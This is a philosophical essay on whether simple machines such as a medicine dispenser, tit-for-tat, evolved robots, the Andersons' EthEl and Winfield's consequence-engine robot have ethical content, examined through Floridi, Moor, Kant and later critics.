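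Floridi's treatment of SmartPaint is harder to defend. This paint changes its electrical properties when the structure under it vibrates in a way that may lead to fractures. He says that it is an agent to an observer who sees both the vibrations and the electrical changes, but not to one who also has a model of how the paint works. But he says of the thermostat that a device loses its autonomy once the observer can see the changes it responds to. By that reasoning, the paint isn't an agent to either observer. If it were, the dispenser would also be an agent to anyone who could see its inputs and outputs but not its table. The paint example supports the criticism in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (Lucas 2012) that Floridi and Sanders's examples are "particularly problematic".

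### Moral goodness as a threshold

On this theory, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Floridi defines good and evil by whether an action enriches or impoverishes what exists, but someone could accept this test for moral agency and define good and evil differently.

Floridi imagines two agents in a hospital, H and W. Both record a patient's condition, adjust the temperature using old and new information, and revise their procedures based on which treatments succeeded or failed. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program. Floridi concludes that if an observer at this level can't tell which is which, both are moral agents.

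Whether a moral agent is good depends on a threshold. Suppose x(t) stands for everything the observer can measure at time t, T is a function that turns these measurements into a single number, and τ is the tolerance, meaning the largest acceptable value. The agent is morally good if

T(x(t)) ≤ τ at every time t.

For the hospital thermostat, T could be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For an email filter, it could be the percentage of messages sorted wrongly. Floridi says that humans set the tolerance by ethical judgement. The agent doesn't need to represent the tolerance or know that it exists.

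The dispenser could have a perfect record by this measure, since it never releases a dose to a patient who refuses, but it still wouldn't be a morally good agent because it isn't an agent. H is a moral agent, though a bad one. The theory therefore requires more than moral conduct. The conduct has to come from a system that can change its own states and rules, although the system doesn't need a mind.

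### Purpose, intention, freedom and responsibility

The argument from H and W works only if the observer's level leaves out nothing that matters to moral agency. Floridi considers four things it might leave out.

One objection concerns purpose. He replies that we could add goal-directed behaviour to the conditions and that machines would meet it too, as Russell and Norvig's goal-based agents do. He leaves it out so that the theory can also cover groups and institutions.

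A critic might also say that a moral agent must mean to do what it does and be aware of doing it. Floridi answers that we have no reliable access to anybody's inner states, so a usable test must rely on what we can observe. On his view, whether an agent knows that it is playing the "moral game" matters only later, when we ask whether it is responsible. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would still count human beings as moral agents if they were zombies without goals or feelings. The point about access is not very convincing, because something can be hard to observe and still be relevant. Juries can't look into a defendant's mind, but they infer intentions from conduct and treat them as important.

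Floridi says that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic. He argues that they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and that they could have chosen differently because they are informed, interactive, autonomous and adaptive. But the coin-flipping vacuum cleaner is also non-deterministic, and nobody would call it free. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that machines choose, which the critic doubts.

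Floridi takes the objection from responsibility most seriously. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, but he separates accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be responsible, it must also have the right intentional states. Parents treat small children as the source of good and bad actions before the children are responsible for them. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives although the search is only a game to it. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother after doing his best to avoid both, so he was accountable but not responsible.

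These examples show that a being can be accountable without being responsible. But children, dogs and Oedipus all have minds, so the examples don't show that something without a mind can be accountable in any sense beyond having caused the outcome. Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009) uses "accountable" and "morally responsible" as equivalents. If that is what the words mean, Floridi has given "accountable" a new sense. That is harmless in itself, but it doesn't explain why we should call the program a moral agent rather than merely a cause.

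Floridi's answer is partly practical. Large teams write software using parts from elsewhere, programs interact in ways nobody foresaw, and the search for a guilty human being may never end. If we treat the program as accountable, we can deal with it directly by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Floridi insists that this doesn't relieve its makers of responsibility. But we can also modify or remove something that is merely a cause. Floridi compares re-engineering a harmful program to raising a river's banks to prevent a flood, and nobody needs to think of the river as a moral agent to do that. Brey (2014) offers an alternative to attributing moral agency to artefacts. He uses the more modest term "moral factors" for the parts of a social and technical network that have moral implications, and the dispenser is certainly one of these.

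### The matchbox machine

Floridi's most detailed example is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie described in 1961. It learns to play noughts and crosses without electronics. MENACE always moves first. If we treat rotations and reflections of the board as the same, it can face 304 positions on its turn, and there is a matchbox for each. Every box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each legal move. To choose a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position.

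After each game, the operator goes back to the boxes the machine used. If the machine lost, the operator removes the bead it drew from each box. After a draw, the operator replaces that bead with two of the same kind, and after a win, with four. Suppose the box for the opening move contains two beads for each of the three openings (centre, corner and side). The machine has a 1/3 chance of starting in the centre. If it starts there and loses, one of the five remaining beads is for the centre, so the chance falls to 1/5. If it wins, five of nine beads are for the centre, so the chance rises to 5/9. After enough games, the machine never loses.

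Floridi describes MENACE at three levels:

- An observer who sees a single game sees moves that don't simply follow from the opponent's moves. MENACE is interactive and autonomous, but nothing shows that its way of choosing can change.
- An observer who sees a whole tournament notices that it loses less and less often. Its rule for choosing moves seems to be changing, so MENACE is also adaptable and therefore an agent.
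- An observer who also sees the boxes, the beads and the operator's instructions finds that the instructions never change. Only the number of beads does, and this is part of the machine's state. MENACE is no longer adaptable and no longer an agent.

In textbook notation, the tournament observer sees a series of policies g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, one for each game. The observer with the instructions sees one fixed pair of functions, remember and command, and a state that contains the beads. We can describe any learning program in the second way by putting everything that changes into the state. Floridi accepts that programs that learn turn out to be "simply following rules" when someone reveals the code. But he also says that a system whose rules are stored in its visible state may count as adaptable for that reason. So whether the matchbox machine counts as adaptable depends on whether we describe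 the beads as a stored rule or merely as part of the state, and the matchboxes themselves don't determine which description to use.

### Whether agency can depend on the observer

Floridi denies that moral agency is subjective, even if MENACE is an agent to one person and not to another. Water isn't subjectively H₂O, he says, just because we describe it at the level of chemistry. A level picks out features that a system really has, and we choose it for a purpose we can be asked to justify. He also doubts that something stops being a moral agent when a finer description explains its behaviour. If it did, neuroscience might one day show that human beings aren't moral agents either.

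The second reply is a good answer to anyone who says a machine can't be an agent because we know how it works. But it is awkward for Floridi, because this is how MENACE loses its agency. The comparison with water is also imperfect. Chemistry adds to what we know about water from drinking it, whereas the reader of the instructions and the tournament observer give opposite answers to the same question. Floridi can say they are answering two questions, one about MENACE as a player and one about it as a mechanism. That makes sense if "agent" is only a tool for analysis, as it is for Russell and Norvig. It is harder to accept when the question is whom to hold accountable for a patient's death. Floridi links the accountability of software to users now seldom having access to its code, which implies that a company could make its product a moral agent for its customers by keeping the code secret.

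Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use Floridi and Sanders's own method of levels of abstraction against them. They distinguish the user's view of a system from the designer's, and imagine agents whose behavior is set by a table. If nothing can modify the table, the agent isn't a moral agent from the designer's view, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. The dispenser is an agent of this kind. They argue that the designer keeps a strong responsibility even if the agent can rewrite its whole table. Lucas denies that there are natural levels of abstraction, and finds the one that Floridi and Sanders use for morality too artificial and too simple.

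Other critics doubt that the three conditions pick out agents at any level. Figà-Talamanca says in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that an octopus's tentacles also meet them. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, point out that a system for hiring staff or diagnosing patients can make decisions with serious moral effects without understanding justice or harm. They think we can recognise its moral role without granting it moral agency. Like Johnson and other defenders of a mental-state requirement, they hold that a system without mental states can behave but cannot act.

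### Tit-for-tat

Game theorists have used moral words for far simpler systems than those Floridi has in mind, usually when discussing the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can respond to what happened in earlier rounds.

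Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then does whatever the other player did in the previous round. If its percept is the other player's last move, it is a simple reflex agent:

g(cooperate) = cooperate  
g(defect) = defect

The opponent's last move must be stored somewhere, but tit-for-tat doesn't have to store it. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reprints the strategy's original Fortran program from the second of the computer tournaments that made it famous. The program receives six inputs, including the turn number, both scores and a random number, but it uses only the opponent's last move, which it returns as its output. That input is already set to "cooperate" before the first round.

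With two percepts and two actions, there are only four deterministic reflex policies, which also include always defecting and always cooperating. The table below shows how many points each strategy in the left-hand column earns over five rounds against each strategy in the top row.

| | Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Always defect | 9 | 5 | 25 |
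| Always cooperate | 15 | 0 | 15 |

How well tit-for-tat does depends heavily on the other players. Against a constant defector it loses by 4 points to 9, because the defector exploits it in the first round. But in a group of two tit-for-tat players and one defector, where everybody plays everybody else, each tit-for-tat player finishes with 19 points and the defector with 18. If an unconditional cooperator replaces one of the tit-for-tat players, the defector wins with 34 points, to 19 for tit-for-tat and 15 for the cooperator.

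In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a tournament of this kind. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport entered, won against 13 other entries, and then won again in a field of 63. Axelrod put its success down to five properties. It was nice (it never defected first), provocable, forgiving (it could return to cooperation after a defection), non-envious (it wasn't designed to outperform its opponent) and simple.

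Later work has made tit-for-tat's victory look less general. Knight and colleagues used the surviving code from the second tournament to rerun it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and a similar but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. They also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries did well in more varied fields and when moves sometimes went wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper and colleagues (2017) ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Tit-for-tat never won the tournament, and it never won a match because it can't score more than its opponent.

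Generosity sometimes does better. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that Stewart and Plotkin reran Axelrod's competition in 2012 with some new strategies, and that one called ZDGTFT-2 had the highest average score. This strategy forces the relation

s_X − 3 = 2(s_Y − 3)

between its own average score s_X and its opponent's score s_Y. If the opponent averages 2.5 points a round, ZDGTFT-2 averages only 2. It accepts the larger share of any loss from failed cooperation. Winning can also have little to do with virtue. In a tournament for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's, a team from Southampton University came first, but *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) quotes a complaint that its strategy violated the spirit of a game in which the prisoners can't communicate.

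None of this makes tit-for-tat less nice, because niceness in Axelrod's sense doesn't depend on winning. But the results undermine the idea that a simple, decent rule will do well everywhere. Floridi and Sanders wouldn't count tit-for-tat as a moral agent, because it only reacts and its rule never changes. Borufsen's program has a better claim to be one. Every 25 turns it checks how cooperative its opponent has been and may switch between its normal and defecting modes. Someone who had watched its matches but never seen the Fortran code might well think it had adapted.

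### Moral robots in a single game

The philosopher Peter Danielson took the idea further in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He wrote simple programs that played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and argued that moral players, which accept limits on pursuing their own advantage, can do better than amoral ones. His players may meet only once, with no previous move to copy, so they can test one another's principles before they choose. A conditional cooperator cooperates with players that would cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator does the same, except that it defects against players that would cooperate with anybody.

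The reciprocal cooperator earns more because it exploits unconditional cooperators. Danielson defends it as the more rational kind of moral agent, though many people would think the exploitation makes it less moral. His players also need more than a reflex, because they have to run another program or reason about it to predict what it would do. Tit-for-tat can avoid prediction only because the other player has already moved.

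### Robots that evolve to help

Biologists have a strict definition of altruism that doesn't mention motives. A behaviour is altruistic if it benefits another individual at a direct cost to the one who performs it. Hamilton's rule says that such behaviour will spread when

rb − c > 0

where c is the cost to the altruist, b the benefit to the recipient, and r their genetic relatedness. If helping costs 1 unit of reproductive success and gives the recipient 3, it spreads when r is greater than 1/3. It should therefore evolve between full siblings, for whom r is 1/2, but not between first cousins, for whom it is 1/8.

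*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010) describes a way to study this with robots. Ten wheeled robots, each about the size of a sugar cube, moved around a square arena with one white wall and three black ones. Each had five infrared distance sensors and two vision sensors. One robot could push a small token to the white wall and earn 1 fitness unit for itself. A large token needed at least two robots to push it, but earned 1 unit for every robot in the group. The experimenters then bred new robots from those with the highest fitness.

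*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) reports that when there were only large tokens, robots evolved to push them together. When there were both large and small tokens, groups of unrelated robots evolved to push the small ones, while related robots cooperated on the large ones even though this lowered their own fitness. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) found that the tendency to behave altruistically in simulated groups of foraging robots depended on relatedness, costs and benefits.

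Helping can evolve even in robots without memory. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) began with a population of 100 simulated robots that could perceive their surroundings but couldn't remember the past. Each robot worked with a random, unrelated partner (r = 0) in one condition and with a clone of itself (r = 1) in the other. Each condition had ten simulations of 500 generations. Robots paired with clones evolved to help them often. In all ten simulations with unrelated partners, the robots became efficient foragers that hardly ever helped. They helped even less often than they would have by chance, which the experimenters measured by making the partner invisible. Robots in both conditions had the same limits on perception and memory, so a memoryless agent can be either helpful or unhelpful, depending on what selection has favoured.

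### Borrowed words

One objection to calling these strategies and robots "nice" or "altruistic" is that the words lose most of their meaning when applied to things other than people. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a physics review, says that tit-for-tat "does not wish to exploit others" and tries to maximise the total payoff. Tit-for-tat only copies the other player's last move and has no wishes. It also does not behave as if it wanted to maximise the total. Over five rounds, it and a constant defector earn 13 points between them, while an unconditional cooperator and the same defector would earn 25.

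Calling tit-for-tat "forgiving" is also a stretch, since two forgiving people would overlook a single mistake. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, the first defects in the round after that, and they keep taking turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts them. While this lasts, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

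The program's niceness also depends on how the tournament encodes moves. In the Fortran tournament, 0 stands for cooperation and 1 for defection, and the input for the opponent's last move starts at 0. If the organisers had used 0 for defection and changed nothing else, the same line of code would have defected in the first round and would no longer have been nice. When altruism lowers a robot's fitness score, the robot leaves fewer copies of its controller in the next generation, but nothing bad happens to the robot itself.

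The best reply is that these are technical terms with exact definitions, and that what they describe can matter morally whatever the motive. Suppose two care homes each use a simple program to decide every week whether to lend the other spare medicines that it needs. If both programs are nice in Axelrod's sense, neither home will be the first to hold medicines back, and patients in both will be better off. We call a law cruel or a treaty fair on similar grounds, without supposing that either has feelings. The programs would deserve no credit, but Floridi never claimed that they would. However, the reply depends on there being patients who are affected, and nobody was better or worse off for the points in Axelrod's tournaments.

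## The view that ethics needs predicted consequences or stated principles

On the third view, a machine does ethics only if it uses morally relevant information, such as who could get hurt or what a patient has agreed to, to decide what to do. It might predict the consequences of each possible action or apply a stated principle to the case. Tit-for-tat, the evolved robots and the medicine dispenser may all behave well, but none of them works out what it should do, so on this view none of them does ethics.

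Much of the engineering work on ethical machines assumes something like this view. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 ethical machines that researchers had built or described in enough detail to build. They left out any machine that wasn't explicitly sensitive to ethical variables.

### Acting from ethics

Moor thinks people who work on robot ethics should aim for explicit agents, because these can act from ethics and not merely in accordance with it. Full ethical agents may never exist, and he says settling for implicit ones means being "content with too little".

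Immanuel Kant distinguished between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty. In his example, a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price only because cheating is bad for business does the first but not the second. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, apply the same idea to machines. They argue that a machine could give all the right answers and still lack something essential, because it had no principle to justify them. They also think that principles would help a machine in situations its programmers hadn't foreseen, and would let the people affected judge whether its reasons were acceptable.

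The Andersons take only part of Kant's idea. Kant's dutiful shopkeeper cares about honesty, but a machine can consult a principle without caring about anything. The Andersons reply that free will and intentionality matter for holding an agent responsible, but that an agent can do the right thing and justify it without having either.

Moor similarly points out that a chess program has no consciousness or free will but plays well because it receives the right information about the game and processes it properly. The rules of chess define winning, though, and ethics has no such agreed standard. Moor accepts that there may be no algorithm for ethics, but he says people make ethical decisions without one, so a robot could use an equivalent procedure. He would test a robot mainly by asking it to justify its decisions, because people disagree too much about the right answers for a simple comparison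 with human choices.

### Learning a principle from cases

The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen built a program called MedEthEx that advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Three duties bear on the choice: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm, and to do good. The philosopher W. D. Ross called such duties prima facie, meaning that each holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. The Andersons wanted a program to learn such a procedure from cases in which ethicists agreed on the answer.

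They describe each action by how far it satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale from +2 to −2. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life, because he has an irrational fear of it. The scores might be:

| | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Accept the refusal | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Difference | −2 | +4 | +4 |

If the patient had thought the matter through and no such fear had influenced him, accepting his refusal might score +2 for autonomy, and the difference would be −3. A principle can then be a set of minimum differences. For example, if the principle is to try again only when the difference is at least −2 for autonomy and at least 1 for avoiding harm, it would justify challenging the frightened patient but not the other one.

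The program learned its minimum differences by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It started from the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other, which covers every right answer and every wrong one. The Andersons then gave it four cases with the correct answer, and the same four with the actions reversed as incorrect examples. The program narrowed its hypothesis until it covered all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. On this scoring the dilemma has 18 possible cases, and the principle also gave the right answer in the 14 that the Andersons hadn't given the program.

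Under the principle, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm, even slightly, or seriously violate the duty to do good. As far as the Andersons know, nobody had stated this principle before.

This is a neat result, but the domain is tiny. The correct answers came from a discussion by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the Andersons assumed that other bioethicists would agree. A table of 18 rows would give the same advice, though it wouldn't show what the cases had in common.

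### EthEl and the refused dose

The Andersons used the same principle in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor tells it when the medicine is due, how much harm could result from missing it (none, some or considerable), and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The doctor also enters the greatest benefit the patient could expect and how long it would take to lose it.

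EthEl uses these entries to calculate how the duties change over time. It reminds the patient once the principle favours a reminder. If the patient ignores the reminder, EthEl keeps calculating and notifies the doctor or another overseer once the principle favours that.

Suppose "some" harm counts as 1 and "considerable" harm as 2, harm builds up evenly, and EthEl notifies the doctor when it reaches 1. If a patient refuses a heart medicine that she needs within four hours to avoid considerable harm, EthEl will notify the doctor after two hours. If missing another medicine would cause some harm after twelve hours, EthEl will wait twelve hours. It may never notify anyone about a refused vitamin pill. The dispenser would call a nurse immediately in all three cases, because its second rule treats every refused dose the same way.

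EthEl's decision seems better. A patient who doesn't want a vitamin pill may reasonably resent a visit from the nurse, and a nurse called about every refused vitamin may be slow to come when a patient refuses heart medicine. But the dispenser could match EthEl if we added an input that switched on when a refusal became dangerous and had the dispenser call the nurse only then. EthEl's advantage is that one principle covers every medicine. When a doctor prescribes a new drug, she enters a few facts about it and nobody has to write a new rule. EthEl can also cite the approaching harm as its reason for notifying her.

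EthEl doesn't predict much, however. It has no model of the patient's body, so the doctor has to predict the harm, and the program only calculates how close it is. The Andersons claim that EthEl minimally satisfies Moor's definition of an explicit agent in a limited domain. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would presumably disagree, because they count even a utility maximiser as implicit if its conduct leaves nothing open.

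Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) extended this approach to a simulated robot and a real one that care for elderly people. A version the Andersons presented in 2017 has ten possible perceptions, including "low battery", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". It scores six actions against seven duties and uses a principle to choose an action. In one example, reminding a patient scores +1 for honouring commitments and every other action scores −1. The robot reminds the patient, although charging its battery would do more to keep it ready for work.

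If each of the ten perceptions is a yes-or-no input, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. A table with that many rows could replace both the duties and the principle without changing the robot's behavior. The system would still need a record of past events, since "reminded" and "warned" are among the perceptions.

The table would lose the explanation. In Scientific American, the Andersons imagine a robot in a care home that gives the television remote to another resident when you have asked for it. The robot explains that this is fair because you watched your favourite programme the day before. Somebody could add a column of ready-made explanations to a table, but they would be the programmer's reasons for writing each row. A machine that compares duties can give a reason that also describes how it reached the decision.

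### A robot that simulates the future

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a machine that predicts consequences for itself. It contains a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. Every half second the robot goes through the same loop:

1. It takes its own position and direction, and those of anyone nearby, from a tracking system.
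2. For each action it could take next, it simulates the following ten seconds.
3. It rates how dangerous each simulated outcome is for itself and for the others.
4. It uses these ratings to select an action.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a human walking towards a hole while the robot is nearby. A danger rating of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

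| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chooses an action safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead right and bumps into her, which puts it at some risk but keeps her out of the hole. The rule resembles Asimov's First Law, including the part about inaction, because the robot also rates standing still as an action.

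As written, the rule can let the robot enter the hole needlessly. Suppose the human is in danger only if the robot turns right and bumps into her. She isn't equally safe under all four actions, so the rule allows any of the other three, including the one that takes the robot into the hole. The version in the experiments avoided this by adding scores together. One score drew the robot towards its destination, a stronger one drew it towards anyone in danger, and a penalty applied to actions that would take it into the hole.

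The experiments used small wheeled robots in an arena measuring 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres across. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the human. H couldn't detect the hole and drove forward, but it turned away from anything that came close, so A could save it by getting in its way. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so half a second was enough to test 30 actions for ten simulated seconds each.

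When A was alone, it reached its destination without ever falling into the hole. In every run where H was heading for the hole, A left its route, made H turn away, and then carried on to its destination.

### Two robots in danger

In the last set of trials, a third robot, H2, headed for the hole at the same time as H and from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A saved one robot in 16, both in 3, and neither in 14.

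The scores favoured neither H nor H2, so A tried to reach both and arrived too late for either. Aviva Rutkin of *New Scientist*, whom Gizmodo quoted, wrote that the robot wasted time "fretting over its decision", but the cause was simpler. A saved a robot when small differences in starting time or position made the engine detect one danger before the other. Winfield and colleagues found its success rate surprisingly high and attributed it to this noise.

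Robot A has a model of the world but no memory of its own decisions. The engine starts afresh every half second, so A can turn towards H and then choose again as if it had not yet decided. Storing one bit to record which robot it had set out to save would probably have prevented many of the failures. So predicting consequences well isn't always enough for good conduct, even in a simple emergency.

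Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between the robots H and H2, but decided that such a rule should have an ethical basis and not just an engineering one. This makes sense if one robot stands for a child and the other for an adult. But when two people have an equal claim to help, few ethicists would object to tossing a coin, provided the robot making the choice remembered the result long enough to act on it.

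### An "ethical zombie"

Winfield's short answer in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) is that the robot is "not very" ethical. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had told him that it was ethical in a limited sense, because it could attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions. She did not think this showed that it could choose the right action all things considered.

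Winfield calls the robot an "ethical zombie". It has to follow the rules for minimising harm that its programmers gave it, and it can't justify its decisions afterwards. Even so, he classifies it as an explicit ethical agent, because it simulates the results of its actions and uses ethical rules to choose between them. In his view, this amounts to reasoning about ethics. In *Could we make a moral machine?*, he writes that the biggest lesson of his later experiments was that robots don't need to be sentient to be ethical.

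The Andersons' standard is stricter, since they require a justification that appeals to a principle. Robot A would fail it, although it predicts far more than EthEl does. It's also debatable whether A represents anything moral. Its ratings for danger to the human are the same kind of number as its ratings for danger to itself, except that the rule gives priority to the ratings for the human. Someone who thinks the dispenser doesn't represent consent could reasonably say that A represents collisions and falls but not the wrongness of letting someone fall.

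### Which approaches to ethics need a model

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) requires less of an agent than the Andersons or Winfield do. His "weakly ethical" agent only has to behave in a way that we would consider ethical in a human being, while its designers hold the moral theory. He then asks what designers would have to build if they were consequentialists, deontologists (who judge actions by rules) or virtue ethicists (who judge them by the character traits they show).

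His test case comes from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent can work or play. An agent that works has more than enough food for the winter, while one that plays has none and will die unless a worker feeds it.

A designer who takes the deontological approach can make the agent implicitly ethical, in Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' sense, by removing "play" from its summer options. The agent doesn't need to predict anything, or even represent the possibility of breaking the rule, so it can be a reflex agent like the dispenser. As Bench-Capon points out, it may behave exactly as a consequentialist agent would, but its designer worked out in advance that universal play leads to disaster.

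A consequentialist agent has to predict and evaluate the consequences of its actions for itself, so it needs a model of the world and a way to score outcomes, as a utility-based agent does. Like a chess program, it searches through the situations its actions could lead to, including those that depend on how other agents respond.

In Bench-Capon's design, an agent that follows virtue ethics needs a model to predict consequences, even though virtue ethics judges character and not results. The agent ranks needs from food and safety up to personal fulfilment, and it acts selfishly if it puts one of its own higher needs above someone else's more basic need. To tell whether playing all summer would be selfish, it has to predict whether another agent would have to give something up to keep it alive. It uses these predictions to construct arguments for and against each action, and its ranking determines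 which arguments succeed.

Only the deontological agent can do without a model, and only if its rules forbid actions that it can recognise without predicting their effects. Some rules also require memory. According to Bench-Capon, whether the ant should feed the grasshopper depends on whether the grasshopper was lazy or had agreed with the ant to take turns working.

Having a model isn't always an advantage. If the grasshopper has a gun and the designer never considered that possibility, a consequentialist ant will calculate that it can safely refuse her, and she will shoot it. Bench-Capon's virtuous ant can do better because it can accept new arguments from other agents, including the grasshopper's argument that refusing her would be fatal. He recommends fixed rules for small, well-defined systems, consequentialism for larger well-defined systems, and virtue ethics where designers can't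 foresee enough. The dispenser belongs in the first group, so if he is right, adding a model to it would be a waste of effort.

Winfield (2014) argues in *Robots with Internal Models* that safe and ethical autonomous robots may be impossible without internal models. This is partly a claim about competence in a changing world, and there are also mathematical theorems about such competence. The claim does not imply that a machine without a model has no ethical content, even if such a machine would be unsuitable for a busy street.

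### The same engine with harmful aims

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given real robots moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. They later showed how easily someone could turn an ethical robot against the people it was supposed to help. Their robot watched a person who had to press the correct button to earn a reward. It predicted the outcome of each of five possible actions, and if she moved towards the wrong button, it waved its arms and pointed out the right one. Small changes to how the robot valued the outcomes made it use the same predictions to compete with her or act aggressively towards her.

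We can do the same with the human and the hole. If the rule prefers the most dangerous outcome for the human, and then the safest one for the robot, the robot will stand still or move ahead left while she falls in, even though the simulation predicts outcomes just as well as before.

One reply is that people can corrupt any machine, including the dispenser, which would become lethal if somebody rewired it to release medicine only to patients who are allergic to it. But reversing the engine's score has a wider effect than changing one row of the dispenser's table, because it alters what the engine does in every situation it can simulate, including many that the person who reversed it never thought about. Prediction makes a machine more effective at whatever its score rewards, whether that is helpful or harmful.

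Those who hold that ethics needs predicted consequences can accept this, because they claim only that prediction is necessary. They can add that the machine must also have decent values. But then the difference between robot A, which is ethical, and its harmful twin, which is not, is a short rule about whose danger takes priority. In that respect A is closer to the dispenser than its elaborate simulation makes it seem.

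### Where the values come from

Designers also have to supply that rule. Winfield and colleagues chose to score a fall as 10 and a collision as 4, and to put the human first. The Andersons' program derived its principle itself, but they had chosen the duties, the scale and the cases it learned from. Bench-Capon openly accepts this, since he never claims that the ethics belongs to the agent. It is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks that explicit agents have moved beyond their designers' values.

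People get many of their values from parents and teachers, and we don't usually conclude that their decisions belong to someone else. Supplying a value is also different from deciding what it requires in a particular case. If a doctor prescribes a drug that didn't exist when the Andersons built EthEl, and EthEl notifies the doctor two hours after a refusal, nobody made that decision in advance. The dispenser's makers, by contrast, chose its response to every percept when they wrote the table.

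Unlike these machines, people can also question what they learned. Robot A, for example, can't reconsider whether a collision should score a 4. The philosopher Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network on cases of killing and letting die, argues that a machine unable to revise its first instructions would need a morally perfect designer. Researchers could give the Andersons' program new cases and get a new principle, but they would have to notice for themselves that the old one was wrong.

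A machine that revised its values would need some standard for doing so, and that standard would also have to come from somewhere. People are in the same position when they use some of the values they grew up with to criticise the rest. The outside origin of a machine's values is therefore not enough to show that it isn't doing ethics.

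## The view that ethics needs an agent that acts for reasons

Kant's shopkeeper charges a child the same fair price as anyone else, but only because cheating is bad for business. He does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth, so he deserves no credit for it.

On the fourth view of ethical content, conduct is ethical in the full sense only if the agent can deserve credit or blame for it, and only an agent that acts for reasons can. The medicine dispenser is therefore even further from ethical conduct than the shopkeeper, who at least has a reason for his prices.

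### Right actions and moral worth

Kant says that even when a kind man helps people because he enjoys making them happy, his actions have no true moral worth, because he helps from inclination and not from duty.

More recent accounts have weaker requirements. According to Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly asks why people can deserve different amounts of praise for the same action. One of her examples is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes this is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being, and Jim's humanity is what makes it right to help him. On her account, Huck doesn't need a correct principle to deserve credit, or even to believe that he is acting well.

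Julia Markovits argues that an action has moral worth if the agent performs it for the same reasons that make it right. Cheating a child is wrong because of what it does to the child, so a shopkeeper who charges a child fairly only to protect his trade doesn't meet this condition. A nurse who withholds a drug because the patient has refused it does meet it, but she wouldn't if she withheld the drug because she wanted to start her break.

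The dispenser seems to do surprisingly well here. It holds the dose because the patient refused, and his refusal is what makes holding it right. If that were enough, the dispenser would deserve more credit than the shopkeeper.

### Reasons and stimuli

Whether an agent acts for reasons depends on what it means to act "because" of something. Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why somebody acts from the reasons for which they act. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping explains their absence, but they didn't treat it as a reason to stay away. If they go to the doctor because they keep oversleeping, the oversleeping is a reason for which they act, since they treat it as a consideration in favour of going.

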